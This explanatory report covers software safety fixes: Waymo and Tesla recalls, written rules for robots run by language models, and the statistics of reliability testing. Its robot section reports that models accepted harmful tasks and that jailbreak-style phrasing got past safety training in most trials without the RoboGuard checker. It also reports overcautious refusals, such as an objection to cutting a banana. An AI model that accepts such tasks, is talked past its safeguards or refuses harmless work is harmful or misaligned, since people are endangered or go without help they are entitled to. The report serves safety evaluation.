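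Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This suggests that the problem has shrunk considerably, though schools were closed for part of that time. A violation also has to be recorded before it can lead to a citation, so the lack of citations means more in Austin, where all 519 buses have had cameras since 2024, than it would in a city without them. Waymo found the first event on its own list through internal monitoring, and that event led to no citation. The number of such events since March would be better evidence than the number of citations.

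If Waymo's statement is right, it also implies that the cars needed more than the November update. The company's fixes were supposedly sufficient in December, but violations continued into at least January.

### Keeping cars off the freeway until the software is ready

Waymo responded to another fault by temporarily restricting freeway driving. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 driving systems because their software could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the letter acknowledging recall 26E035, describes the remedy as still under development.

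Keeping the cars off freeways shrinks their operating domain but leaves the fault in place. It prevents them from driving into freeway construction zones even if engineers don't understand why the software misreads those zones. Trips become slower and the company loses customers, which is a good reason to restrict the cars no more than necessary but can also tempt the company to restrict them too little.

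In November 2026 California's motor-vehicle regulator barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in which they had entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide, so its June restriction apparently either had never covered all freeways or had been relaxed. On 19 November it filed a further recall over closed freeway lanes but was still working on a remedy. The company reported no collisions or injuries from those events.

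Five months after the first freeway recall, a company that can update its whole fleet in twelve days had no finished solution to a closely related problem. Working out what new software should do can take much longer than delivering it. A closed lane may look different at every site, with cones in one place and a parked lorry in another. A car that brakes hard for every stray cone on a freeway also creates a hazard.

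Waymo filed another recall on the same day, concerning intersections where a person directs traffic. A car had followed an officer's directions, something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had already completed the update for this recall. Like the Therac-25's errors, each of the company's recalls concerns a new situation that the previous repair did not cover.

### Could software repair a car's power steering?

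The best candidate for a successful software fix involves a hardware fault. On some 2023 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, excess voltage could damage the circuit board components that drive the power steering motor, which helps the driver turn the wheels. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-092* (2025), power steering continued while the car was moving, but could fail once the car stopped and then stay off. The driver could still steer, with more effort.

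A software release that Tesla began sending to cars on 19 October 2023 prevents the excess voltage. Tesla recalled 376,241 American cars in early 2025, after a regulator in another country had concluded that the fault called for a recall, but 99 per cent of them already had the new software. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) shows that all but 528 had it by April 2026. Under the recall, workshops check the software version and update it if necessary, but replace no parts, according to Tesla's instructions in *Update Vehicle Software To Rectify EPAS Functionality* (2025).

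Yet some cars needed new parts. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) records complaints from owners who said that restarting the car restored the steering for a while, but that the fault returned until a workshop replaced the steering rack, the assembly that turns the wheels. It also records more than 50 cars that owners said had to be towed. Tesla counted 3,012 warranty claims that were or might have been related to the fault. It planned no refunds under the recall because every affected car was still under warranty.

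The software update could stop the voltage from damaging a healthy circuit board, but it couldn't repair one that was already damaged. Cars that had already failed needed a mechanic's repair under the warranty. Tesla estimated that about 1 per cent of the recalled cars, or some 3,800, had the defect. A software change was enough for the other 99 per cent.

NHTSA closed its inquiry on 25 June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that the agency said the recall had resolved the matter. BASENOR's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Power Steering Probe After OTA Fix* (2026), a vendor's blog post and so a weak source, adds that complaints fell measurably after the update. The regulator's own lists support this. NHTSA linked 124 owner reports to the fault in its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024), at the end of the first stage of the inquiry, and 128 in the 2026 document of the same title. The lists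 do not overlap completely, so more than four reports were new, but the total hardly grew in over two years.

The inquiry left one public disagreement about how the fault affected moving cars. Tesla maintains that its design prevents any loss of assistance while the car is moving. Its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of EPAS Steering* says the company knows of no resulting crash. NHTSA associated one crash with the fault, in which a driver couldn't complete a right turn and hit another vehicle. Half of the people it interviewed whose steering had failed above 5 miles an hour reported that they couldn't turn the wheel at all, in one case at 75 miles an hour. Owners may have misjudged what happened, or a different fault may have been involved. Tesla's *Revised Chronology of the Defect Determination for SB-25-00-004* denies that the company recalled the cars because of the American investigation.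 The drop in new reports is good evidence that the update worked, but it doesn't settle what happened to the drivers who reported steering failures.

### Why did the steering update do better?

Tesla's engineers had to prevent one electrical event involving the same circuit board in every affected vehicle, and they could presumably reproduce it on a test bench, without traffic, children or weather. Waymo's engineers had to make a car behave properly around buses in thousands of different street scenes each week, with a remote assistant sometimes taking part in the decision.

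How much a software fix reduces a harm depends heavily on how many faults can cause it. Suppose three independent faults can each make a car pass a school bus, causing six, three and one incidents a month. A perfect repair of the most common fault prevents six of the ten incidents. The other four continue, and bystanders can't distinguish them from the ones the company promised to stop. A Therac-25 overdose could come from the race condition, the counter or something nobody has identified, so a perfect repair of any one left patients exposed to the others. On the Tesla, one cause seems to have accounted for nearly all the failures.

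A hardware interlock helps because it can block a dangerous action whichever software error caused it. The Therac-20's interlocks responded to the machine's actual setting, so they worked the same way for a race condition as for a faulty counter, and could protect patients from errors that nobody had found yet. A car near a school bus has no equally simple barrier, because a device that physically stopped the car beside every bus would first have to recognise the bus and its signals, which is the problem the software already has.

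Tesla's drivers also had a mechanical connection that let them turn the wheels when the motor stopped assisting. NHTSA's *Loss of Power Steering Assist* (2025) describes the danger as greater steering effort, especially at low speed, so a failed repair would have left them with heavy steering. The Therac-25's patients had no second protection, and the pilots of the 737 MAX had only moments to recognise what MCAS was doing and switch it off. Relying on a software fix, and finding out in service whether it works, is safer when something else limits the harm if the fix fails.

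Safety also depends on whether people keep using the machine before the cause is fixed. The Tyler hospital resumed treatment after finding no fault, and airlines kept flying the 737 MAX, relying on a reminder to pilots. In both cases people died while the real cause was still in place. Austin's schools asked Waymo to pause for about eight hours on school days, which would have protected children from every version of the fault during those hours, including undiagnosed ones. Waymo refused, and nobody died as a result, but it could not have known at the time that its list of causes was complete.

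### How can an update create a new fault?

Waymo's August 2025 release changed the predictions used by the feature that moves a car out of the way of a bus, but not the feature itself. An engineer who reviewed only the changed code would have seen a new way of predicting what others will do, perhaps better on average, but nothing about school buses.

The number of possible interactions of this kind grows faster than the number of features. A program with 100 features has 4,950 possible pairs, and a change to one feature can affect how it interacts with the other 99. Most pairs do not interact, but a component that supplies predictions to many features is connected to all of them, and a small shift in its output may push any of them past a threshold.

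The same could happen in the warehouse. Suppose the robot has an old, rarely triggered rule to move on when it blocks someone's way. The maker then retrains the part of the software that predicts where people will walk. The new version is more accurate overall, but it more often predicts that a worker standing at a shelf is about to step into the aisle. That prediction triggers the old rule, and the robot moves forward past a worker who is standing still with her back to it. No programmer has changed the rule, and the retrained part may score better than the old one on every test of prediction.

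An update can also remove a protection that nobody recognised as one. AECL at first made the Therac-25's operators retype treatment data, but later let them confirm it by pressing the return key. This saved time, but Leveson and Turner count it among the changes that made the machine easier to use at the expense of safety. They recommend that developers record the reasons for design decisions so that later changes don't undo them by accident. Waymo's developers, for example, might have usefully noted that the feature for clearing the way relied on the assumption that a car waiting for a school bus would rarely count as an obstacle. But they would have had to notice that assumption first, which is hard to do when an assumption has always held.

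Repairs carry the same danger as other updates. Waymo released its November 2025 correction together with other improvements to the cars' behaviour around stopped school buses. Releasing them together may have made the cars safer sooner, but it also made it harder to tell which changes helped and which might have caused a later incident. With the correction, a car that stays where it is may now block a bus or a fire engine, which the original feature was meant to prevent. Waymo kept this risk small by limiting the change to school buses with their lights flashing or their stop arm out.

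Companies can reduce the danger by updating a few machines first and watching them before they update the rest. Waymo released its August software gradually, and most cars received it only in mid-September. But the first incident Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, when the release was already in wide use. A fault that appears only in some encounters with stopped school buses can easily go unnoticed while few cars have the new software.

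## Can written rules keep a robot run by a language model safe?

A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. When a language model plans a robot's work, the maker can change the robot's behaviour by editing a page of ordinary English, which counts as a software change. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story, begin with a ban on injuring people. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that in 2009 roboticists still said they couldn't build the laws into robots because "they are in English". Today anyone can paste the laws into a robot's instructions, but the robot may not follow them.

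### From a request to a movement

Suppose a worker asks the warehouse robot to bring her the blue box from the top shelf. Speech-recognition software turns her words into text. The language model receives this text, a description of the surroundings and a list of the robot's skills, such as driving to a named place or picking up a named object. It returns a plan: drive to shelf 12, pick up the blue box, drive back, hand it over. Other software then calculates the path and the motor currents for each step.

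A well-known method called SayCan chooses one skill at a time. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, explain that it multiplies two probabilities:

(chance that the skill serves the request) × (chance that the robot can complete it now).

One way for a robot to choose its next action is to multiply the language model's estimate of how useful each action would be by the estimated chance that the action would succeed from where the robot is. While the robot is at the far end of the hall, "pick up the blue box" might score 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and "drive to shelf 12" might score 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the robot drives first. Neither factor measures harm. A person kneeling under the shelf affects the choice only if the text given to the model mentions her and the model's scores then favour waiting.

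A robot's maker can put written rules into the instructions sent with every request, train the model on examples that follow the rules, or have a separate program check each finished plan against them. Instructions are the easiest to read and change, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow them. Training influences every answer, but nobody can read the rule in the model's parameters. A separate check can block a plan regardless of how the model applied the rules, but its only information about the scene comes from the robot's software.

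A vision-language-action model may output only movements, with no plan that a program could check. The robot's maker then has to rely on instructions, training or a filter on the motor commands.

### A safe request in the wrong room

Chatbot makers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to build a bomb. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues that robots also need to take account of context. The article's senior author, George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, says in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* points out that the tilt of the kettle, the flow of the water and the path of the robot's arm can be identical in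 both cases.

A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish a safe "pour the water" from one given while someone's hand is over the mug. If the request is dangerous one time in a hundred, the filter has to block all hundred or allow the dangerous one. Training it to recognise bad requests better won't help, because nothing is wrong with the request itself. The software has to detect where the hand is.

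The contrast with chatbots is slightly overstated, since whether an answer about a medicine is safe can also depend on who is asking. But a chatbot can ask its user a question and wait for the reply, while a robot's surroundings keep changing as it works.

According to Penn Engineering's summary, Robey and colleagues propose three defences. Developers should give the models clearer, more explicit rules, sometimes called constitutions. They should put safety checks at several stages, so that one failure is less likely to compromise the whole system. They should also train models on data that shows when an action is safe and when it isn't.

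Using several defences helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss one danger in 20, and their misses are unrelated, about one danger in 400 will get past both. But if both rely on a camera that can't see a child behind a counter, both will miss the child, however well the rules are written.

### How well do robot constitutions work?

Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether models recognise such dangers. Sermanet and colleagues started with ordinary photographs from homes and offices. A model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator drew it in. The model then wrote several contexts for each picture, with good and bad instructions for each context. For example, swinging a chainsaw is never appropriate, but cutting up a table with one may be appropriate for a demolition robot and not for a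 robot butler.

Another set of questions came from injury reports collected at about 100 American hospitals. A model turned the reports into scenes, such as one in which a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and must decide whether to put out warning signs. People voted on whether instructions were desirable, which produced 1,140 labels to compare with the models' answers.

For each imagined accident, the model also wrote a rule that would have prevented it, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. Software merged thousands of these rules into constitutions, leaving out duplicates and conflicting rules. To amend a rule, a model invented a situation in which following it would go wrong, then rewrote the rule to cover that situation. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version referred to minimising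 harm.

The team compared 339 constitutions. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, under ordinary conditions.

| Rules in the instructions | Length in characters | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% |
| Two lines titled "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% |
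| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% |

The 128-rule constitution ranked first overall and reduced wrong answers by a quarter, from 16.4 to 12.3 per cent. Part of that gain may come from the wording of the test. With a constitution, the model had to say whether an instruction broke the rules, but without one it had to say whether the instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer. Picking the best of 339 on the same questions also makes the winner look better than it is.

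Two lines of text did slightly better than 128 rules in this test. The long constitution ranked first overall because the ranking also included a test that simulated a corrupted model, where detailed rules left less to the model's own judgement. The published top score of 84.3 per cent is the average of the two tests. If the main worry is an honest mistake, 300,000 characters of rules don't seem worthwhile, since the model takes longer to process them and hardly anyone will read them.

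More rules can also produce silly refusals. In a live video-call demonstration, a model with a generated constitution correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, because its rules protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a constitution can't work without common sense, and they don't intend theirs for uses that require safety guarantees.

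All these scores are for answers about pictures and text, and the tests did not require a robot to move. The team also reports that a robot could reject actions that broke its constitution. That is useful, but it is little evidence of how safely the robot carries out the actions it accepts.

Later versions of the benchmark test situations closer to a robot's work. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models judge the severity of injuries, respect the limits of a particular robot body and notice danger developing in a video. ASIMOV-2.0 also covers rare injuries better, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google's report on a model for robots. Models did worse with images and video than with text, and had trouble keeping within the limits of a given body. Extra training in reasoning helped them follow safety constraints better,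 which supports teaching models rules as well as writing the rules in their instructions.

Smaller models, or models given less time to compute, typically did worse. This matters for a robot because it may need an answer quickly. If a large model takes two seconds to answer, a worker walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 3.2 metres.

Google released a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026, according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in service. *ARC* treats this test as necessary but not sufficient, because it checks a model under test conditions and doesn't establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

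*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* seems too optimistic in suggesting that closing these gaps would enable AI systems to meet standards such as ISO 13849-1, the source of the performance levels. To match level d, a robot that had to make one such judgement an hour could be dangerously wrong at most once in a million judgements. With the top-ranked constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong about once in eight. Some of those errors were harmless refusals, and most hours of warehouse work are easier than the benchmark, but neither fact comes close to making up the difference.

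### Which harmful tasks did models accept?

Azeem and colleagues asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to imagine controlling a robot with arms, vision and speech. The chatbots rated 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and poisoning, as well as ordinary tasks such as making coffee. The team also counted some of the harmful tasks as impossible, such as sorting people into criminals and non-criminals by appearance.

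| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Ratings of impossible tasks as feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

All four chatbots accepted moving people's mobility aids out of their reach, although nobody had said the owners agreed. Carrying a wheelchair to the corner of a room is an ordinary task for a robot, but it can leave someone unable to get away. Two chatbots rejected a task labelled "sexual predation" but accepted photographing a shower room every fifteen minutes. They seem to have rejected the first task because of its alarming name and missed the same harm when it was described plainly.

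The team considers a model unsafe for general use on a robot if it fails even once. That is a reasonable standard for releasing a robot into homes, but rating a task as feasible is weak evidence that a model would do harm. A chatbot that rates theft as physically possible is correct, and in that version of the test the team hadn't asked whether theft was acceptable. When they did ask, the share of wrong ratings across all tasks fell from about a fifth to about an eighth. Prompting a model to consider whether a task is acceptable seems to help, though the team ran each version only once.

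The study also tested how GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, would treat different people. Each prompt described a robot's task, named a personal characteristic and offered a few possible responses, and the team measured the probability the model gave to each response. Mistral gave a probability of at least 0.7 to rating Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as a high security risk. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in factory work. It almost always favoured asking a non-disabled person over a disabled person to cook dinner, whatever the disability. It also predicted that a "Gypsy" person's office would be dirty but not a "Romani" person's, although both words refer to the same group.

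These prompts gave the models almost no other information. A careful designer would leave someone's religion out of a patrol robot's instructions, but the robot can still pick up such details from conversation or its cameras. If it then follows some people around or keeps its distance from others, a rule against injuring people won't stop it.

The chatbots in that study are almost three years old, and newer models have done better with obviously harmful requests. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) found that a robot planner based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o rejected almost 99 per cent of such requests when they were plainly worded. Their tasks differed from those of Azeem and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't show how much models have improved. They also didn't test for discrimination. The weaknesses that ASIMOV-2.0 found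 with video and robot bodies were in frontier models from 2025.

### Checking the plan against the scene

Ravichandran and colleagues built RoboGuard, a program that checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. Its designers first give it a description of the robot's skills and a few general rules. In the experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas.

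While the robot works, its mapping software keeps a list of places and objects and of how they connect. A second language model reads this map and works through the rules one at a time, turning each into exact conditions on the robot's actions. This model never sees the user's request, so a user can't talk it out of the rules. In the warehouse, if the map shows someone kneeling in aisle 3, "harm nobody" might become

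G ¬goto(aisle 3),

where G means "at all times" and ¬ means "not". RoboGuard joins the conditions from all n rules into one formula, φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, which holds only if every condition does.

Conventional code, rather than the language model, then converts the formula into a small state machine (a set of conditions with fixed rules for moving between them) and feeds in the plan's steps in order. If the machine finishes in a permitted state, the robot carries out the original plan. Otherwise RoboGuard substitutes a plan that satisfies the formula.

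The team tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone, each in ten wordings and three simulated settings. As a worst case, the team used harmful requests deliberately phrased to get past a model's safety training.

| Requests in simulation | Carried out without RoboGuard | Carried out with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 100% | 100% |
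| Harmful, plainly worded | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, phrased to get past safety training | 92.3% | 2.3% |

That is a large reduction from a software change alone, and each check needed only one query to a language model. The team also tested RoboGuard on a real wheeled robot. With it, the robot carried out none of 35 harmful requests; without it, the robot carried out all of them when they were phrased to get past safety training. This agrees with the simulation but doesn't show that the real robot was safer than the simulated one, because a true failure rate of 2.3 per cent would produce no failures in 35 attempts about 44 per cent of the time.

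RoboGuard's effect on useful work is less certain. It blocked none of the harmless tasks, but the team used only ten, mostly finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. If it wrongly blocked one harmless task in ten on average, it would still allow all ten about 35 per cent of the time. A harder test would use harmless tasks that resemble harmful ones, such as fetching a hammer for a carpenter.

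Some harmful requests got through because the second model failed to recognise that a tool, such as a hammer, could be a weapon. The conventional code enforces whatever formula it receives, so the remaining failures came from missing or wrong conditions. In one set of tests, the rate of harmful plans was 4.3 per cent when the model reasoned step by step and 12.8 per cent when it had to write the formula straight away.

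RoboGuard also depends on the map. In one trial the team told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard wrote a new condition and stopped the robot from approaching. This is how a context-dependent rule should work, but if the mapping software had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no basis for the condition.

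### Does a right answer lead to a safe movement?

Suppose a robot has to pour boiling water into a mug with an opening eight centimetres wide. Its language model applies the rule that water must go into the mug and never onto a hand. It detects no hands nearby and correctly approves the plan. Then someone nudges the mug five centimetres to one side. If the arm still aims at the centre of the mug's old position, the water misses the opening and runs across the table towards whoever is sitting there, even though the model would pass any written test about hot water.

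The cause of a failed movement can't be identified from the failure alone. *Physical AI*, the survey by Gao and colleagues, discusses a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the arm may have moved too late, and better written rules would not correct any of these problems.

Even perfect judgement does little for safety when the robot often misjudges positions. If the model judges the situation correctly in 99 cases out of 100 and the robot locates a mug accurately enough in 95, both go right in about 94, assuming the errors are unrelated. Written rules that eliminated every error of judgement would raise that only to 95. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) accordingly separates decision safety, whether an action suits the situation,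 from action safety, whether the movement is feasible and stays within physical limits.

Few experiments test written rules on movement itself. When Peng and colleagues added a correct safety rule to the instruction for stacking objects, some models did worse, so a correct rule evidently doesn't guarantee safer movement.

A buyer can learn more from a model's bad answer to a harmful request than from a good one. If the model agrees to take away someone's wheelchair, and the robot is strong enough to do it, the danger is clear without a physical trial. A model that refuses has passed one necessary test, but the robot could still run over its owner's foot while fetching a drink.

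Developers can make the rules account for uncertain perception. *Contextual safety reasoning and grounding for open world robots* (2026) describes CORE, a system that does this and offers probabilistic guarantees. CORE was tested in simulation and on real robots. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes Google's layered approach, in which the model reasons about safety before acting and triggers lower-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when necessary.

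In the kitchen, a written rule could require the robot to look at the mug again just before pouring. The robot would then notice that the mug had been nudged, and the check would take about a second. The rule wouldn't help if someone reached across the mug after the water had left the kettle.

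## Can testing show that control software is reliably safe?

After repairing a fault, retraining a controller or rewriting its rules, a developer still has to convince other people that the robot is safe. Running the robot for a long time and counting its dangerous failures can support some safety claims. But this takes far more hours than most people expect, and a software update can take away much of the value of earlier testing.

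### How many hours are enough?

Since a program fails only when it meets an input that it handles wrongly, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the inputs. Suppose each one has a small probability p of triggering a mistake, and the program receives K inputs an hour. The chance that it gets through n hours without failing is

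(1 − p)^(Kn) ≈ e^(−λn), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

If λ is 3/n, this chance is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. A robot with that failure rate or higher would fail in at least 95 per cent of such trials. So if a robot runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, its tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The table applies the rule to the highest rate that each performance level permits. Those levels are used to grade safety functions, but they are also a convenient benchmark for software.

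| Performance level | Rate to stay below, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One robot, non-stop | 1,000 robots, non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 years | 6 weeks |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,425 years | 3.4 years |

Demonstrating level d therefore takes between 3 million test hours, for its upper limit, and 30 million, for its lower limit. A single dangerous failure during testing raises the required hours by more than half, because the bound becomes about 4.7/n.

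Agility Robotics says its earlier Digit humanoids have worked more than 65,000 hours for customers, according to the French technology site Clubic. If no dangerous failure had happened in that time, the dangerous failure rate would be below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is only enough for level a. The company's figure covers hours worked, not dangerous failures, and it combines several versions of the robot. Physical barriers also separated the earlier robots from employees, so the hours provide little evidence about Digit 5, which is meant to work without barriers.

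Repetition weakens the evidence too. Ten thousand trips down the same empty aisle are closer to one test than to ten thousand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor doubts whether the tests are independent, a very long run without failures can eventually reduce her confidence, while some failures can allow it to grow. This is because tests that keep repeating the same easy case would also produce a spotless record.

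### One failure in a billion hours

Airliners have to meet much stricter requirements than warehouse robots. Butler and Finelli considered a system with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could shorten this by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an experiment in which removing six bugs had cut one program's probability of failure per input from nearly 1 to less than 1 in 1,000. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to become reliable enough for the flight. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

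In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found the same pattern in a command-and-control program. Its testers ran it almost twelve times as long, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fleet of 1,000 robots would accumulate that much running time in five years. If its software had thirty such faults, they would cause an error every two months on average, although most of these errors would probably be harmless.

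Littlewood and Strigini also put the question in a form that is easier to use than a confidence limit: how long will the software keep working? For someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, they calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

This is one half when t equals t₀. After 65,000 hours without a failure, there would be an even chance of completing another 65,000 without one. A fleet of 1,000 robots accumulates that many hours in less than three days.

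Engineers know something about their program before they run it. Littlewood and Strigini allow for this, but a short test adds very little to what the engineers already believed. If they are convinced after a thousand-hour test that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing, they must have been almost convinced before the test began. They also need good grounds for that earlier belief, such as a long record with very similar programs.

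A company could still test a robot to level d. Butler and Finelli were pessimistic about failure rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour, and a fleet of 1,000 robots could collect 3 million hours of operation in four months. But the test would take place among the people it is meant to protect, and a design that just missed level d would have about three dangerous failures in that time. The company also could not change the software during the test.

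Driverless cars pose a similar problem because fatal crashes are rare. Americans have about one fatality for every 100 million miles they drive. Strigini cites a 2016 estimate by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that a driverless car would need 275 million miles of test driving to show with 95 per cent confidence that it matched this rate. The estimate follows the rule of three, applied to miles instead of hours. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Prior knowledge can reduce it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, put it at 69 million miles for a developer who is already 90 per cent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. But a developer with good reason to be that sure must already have done most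 of the work of showing that the cars are safe.

### Does the count start again after an update?

On the strictest view, the count of safe miles starts again from zero after every software update. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, say that under IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, past operation counts as evidence only if the system and the conditions of use are identical. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. At that rate, they covered about 22 million miles in the 11 weeks between the faulty release of 20 August and the start of the correction on 5 November, though somewhat fewer on the new software, since most cars received it only in mid-September. If nobody had died in those 22 million miles, the rule of three would have shown only that the release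 was no more than about twelve times as deadly as an average driver.

Salako and colleagues consider the strict view excessive because small changes seldom make a system drastically less reliable. They count evidence from the old version towards the new one if there is a separate argument that the new one is no worse. The effect is easiest to see in a simplified calculation. Suppose that an engineer, having watched the old version, is 95 per cent sure that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ an hour and 90 per cent sure that the new version is at least as safe. She can then be at least

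0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85

sure that the new version's rate is below 10⁻⁶. More hours with the old version could raise the 0.95 but not the 0.90, so with this argument she can never guarantee more than 90 per cent.

Her 90 per cent needs evidence to support it, and Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often repairs to similar systems, under similar procedures, have made matters worse. Few robot makers publish such a record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is also no upper limit to the damage a bad repair can do. The only way they see to gain high confidence that a repair has added no new fault is to run the program for a long time.

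Confidence that an update is safer does not always reduce the testing it needs. In one case in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a first version drives 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor is 80 per cent confident that the second version is safer. The second version still needs significantly more testing than the first did, because the assessor had strong independent grounds for trusting the first. Her only grounds for trusting the second are that it is probably better, which leaves a 20 per cent chance that it is worse by an unknown amount.

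The same reasoning applies when the surroundings change but the software doesn't. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses the example of a car with a good winter record in a city where summer is about to begin. Its developer can compare how often dangerous situations arise in each season to judge whether summer is no worse. A warehouse owner could make the same comparison before moving a robot to another building, if someone has counted the dangerous situations in both.

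Bishop and colleagues propose that a company predict only that its fleet will probably have no accident over the next stretch of driving, and extend the prediction as experience builds up. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has a 90 per cent chance of running another 111 without one. If the company then doubles its fleet, those 111 hours pass in half the time. Bishop and colleagues use more cautious mathematics, but they also advise a company to expand no faster than its record allows. This is a sensible way to introduce a robot, but it limits the harm from a bad design without showing beforehand that the design is good.

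### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. No other robot that moves among the public has a comparable record. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The last column gives a 95 per cent interval for the reduction in the crash rate, which is calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and assumes that the human rate is exact.

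| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 85–99% |

The reduction in serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for people driving the same distance, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Waymo's cars also had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers, and 15 with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with 169. The counts include every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever caused it.

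Waymo updates these figures itself. The latest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to HumanProgress, a website that collects good news, it found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer at intersections than the human benchmarks.

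Whether the comparison is fair depends on how Waymo calculates the human rate. The company gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate because people fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The airbag comparison, which has no such correction, also shows an 82 per cent reduction. Waymo has not adjusted for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

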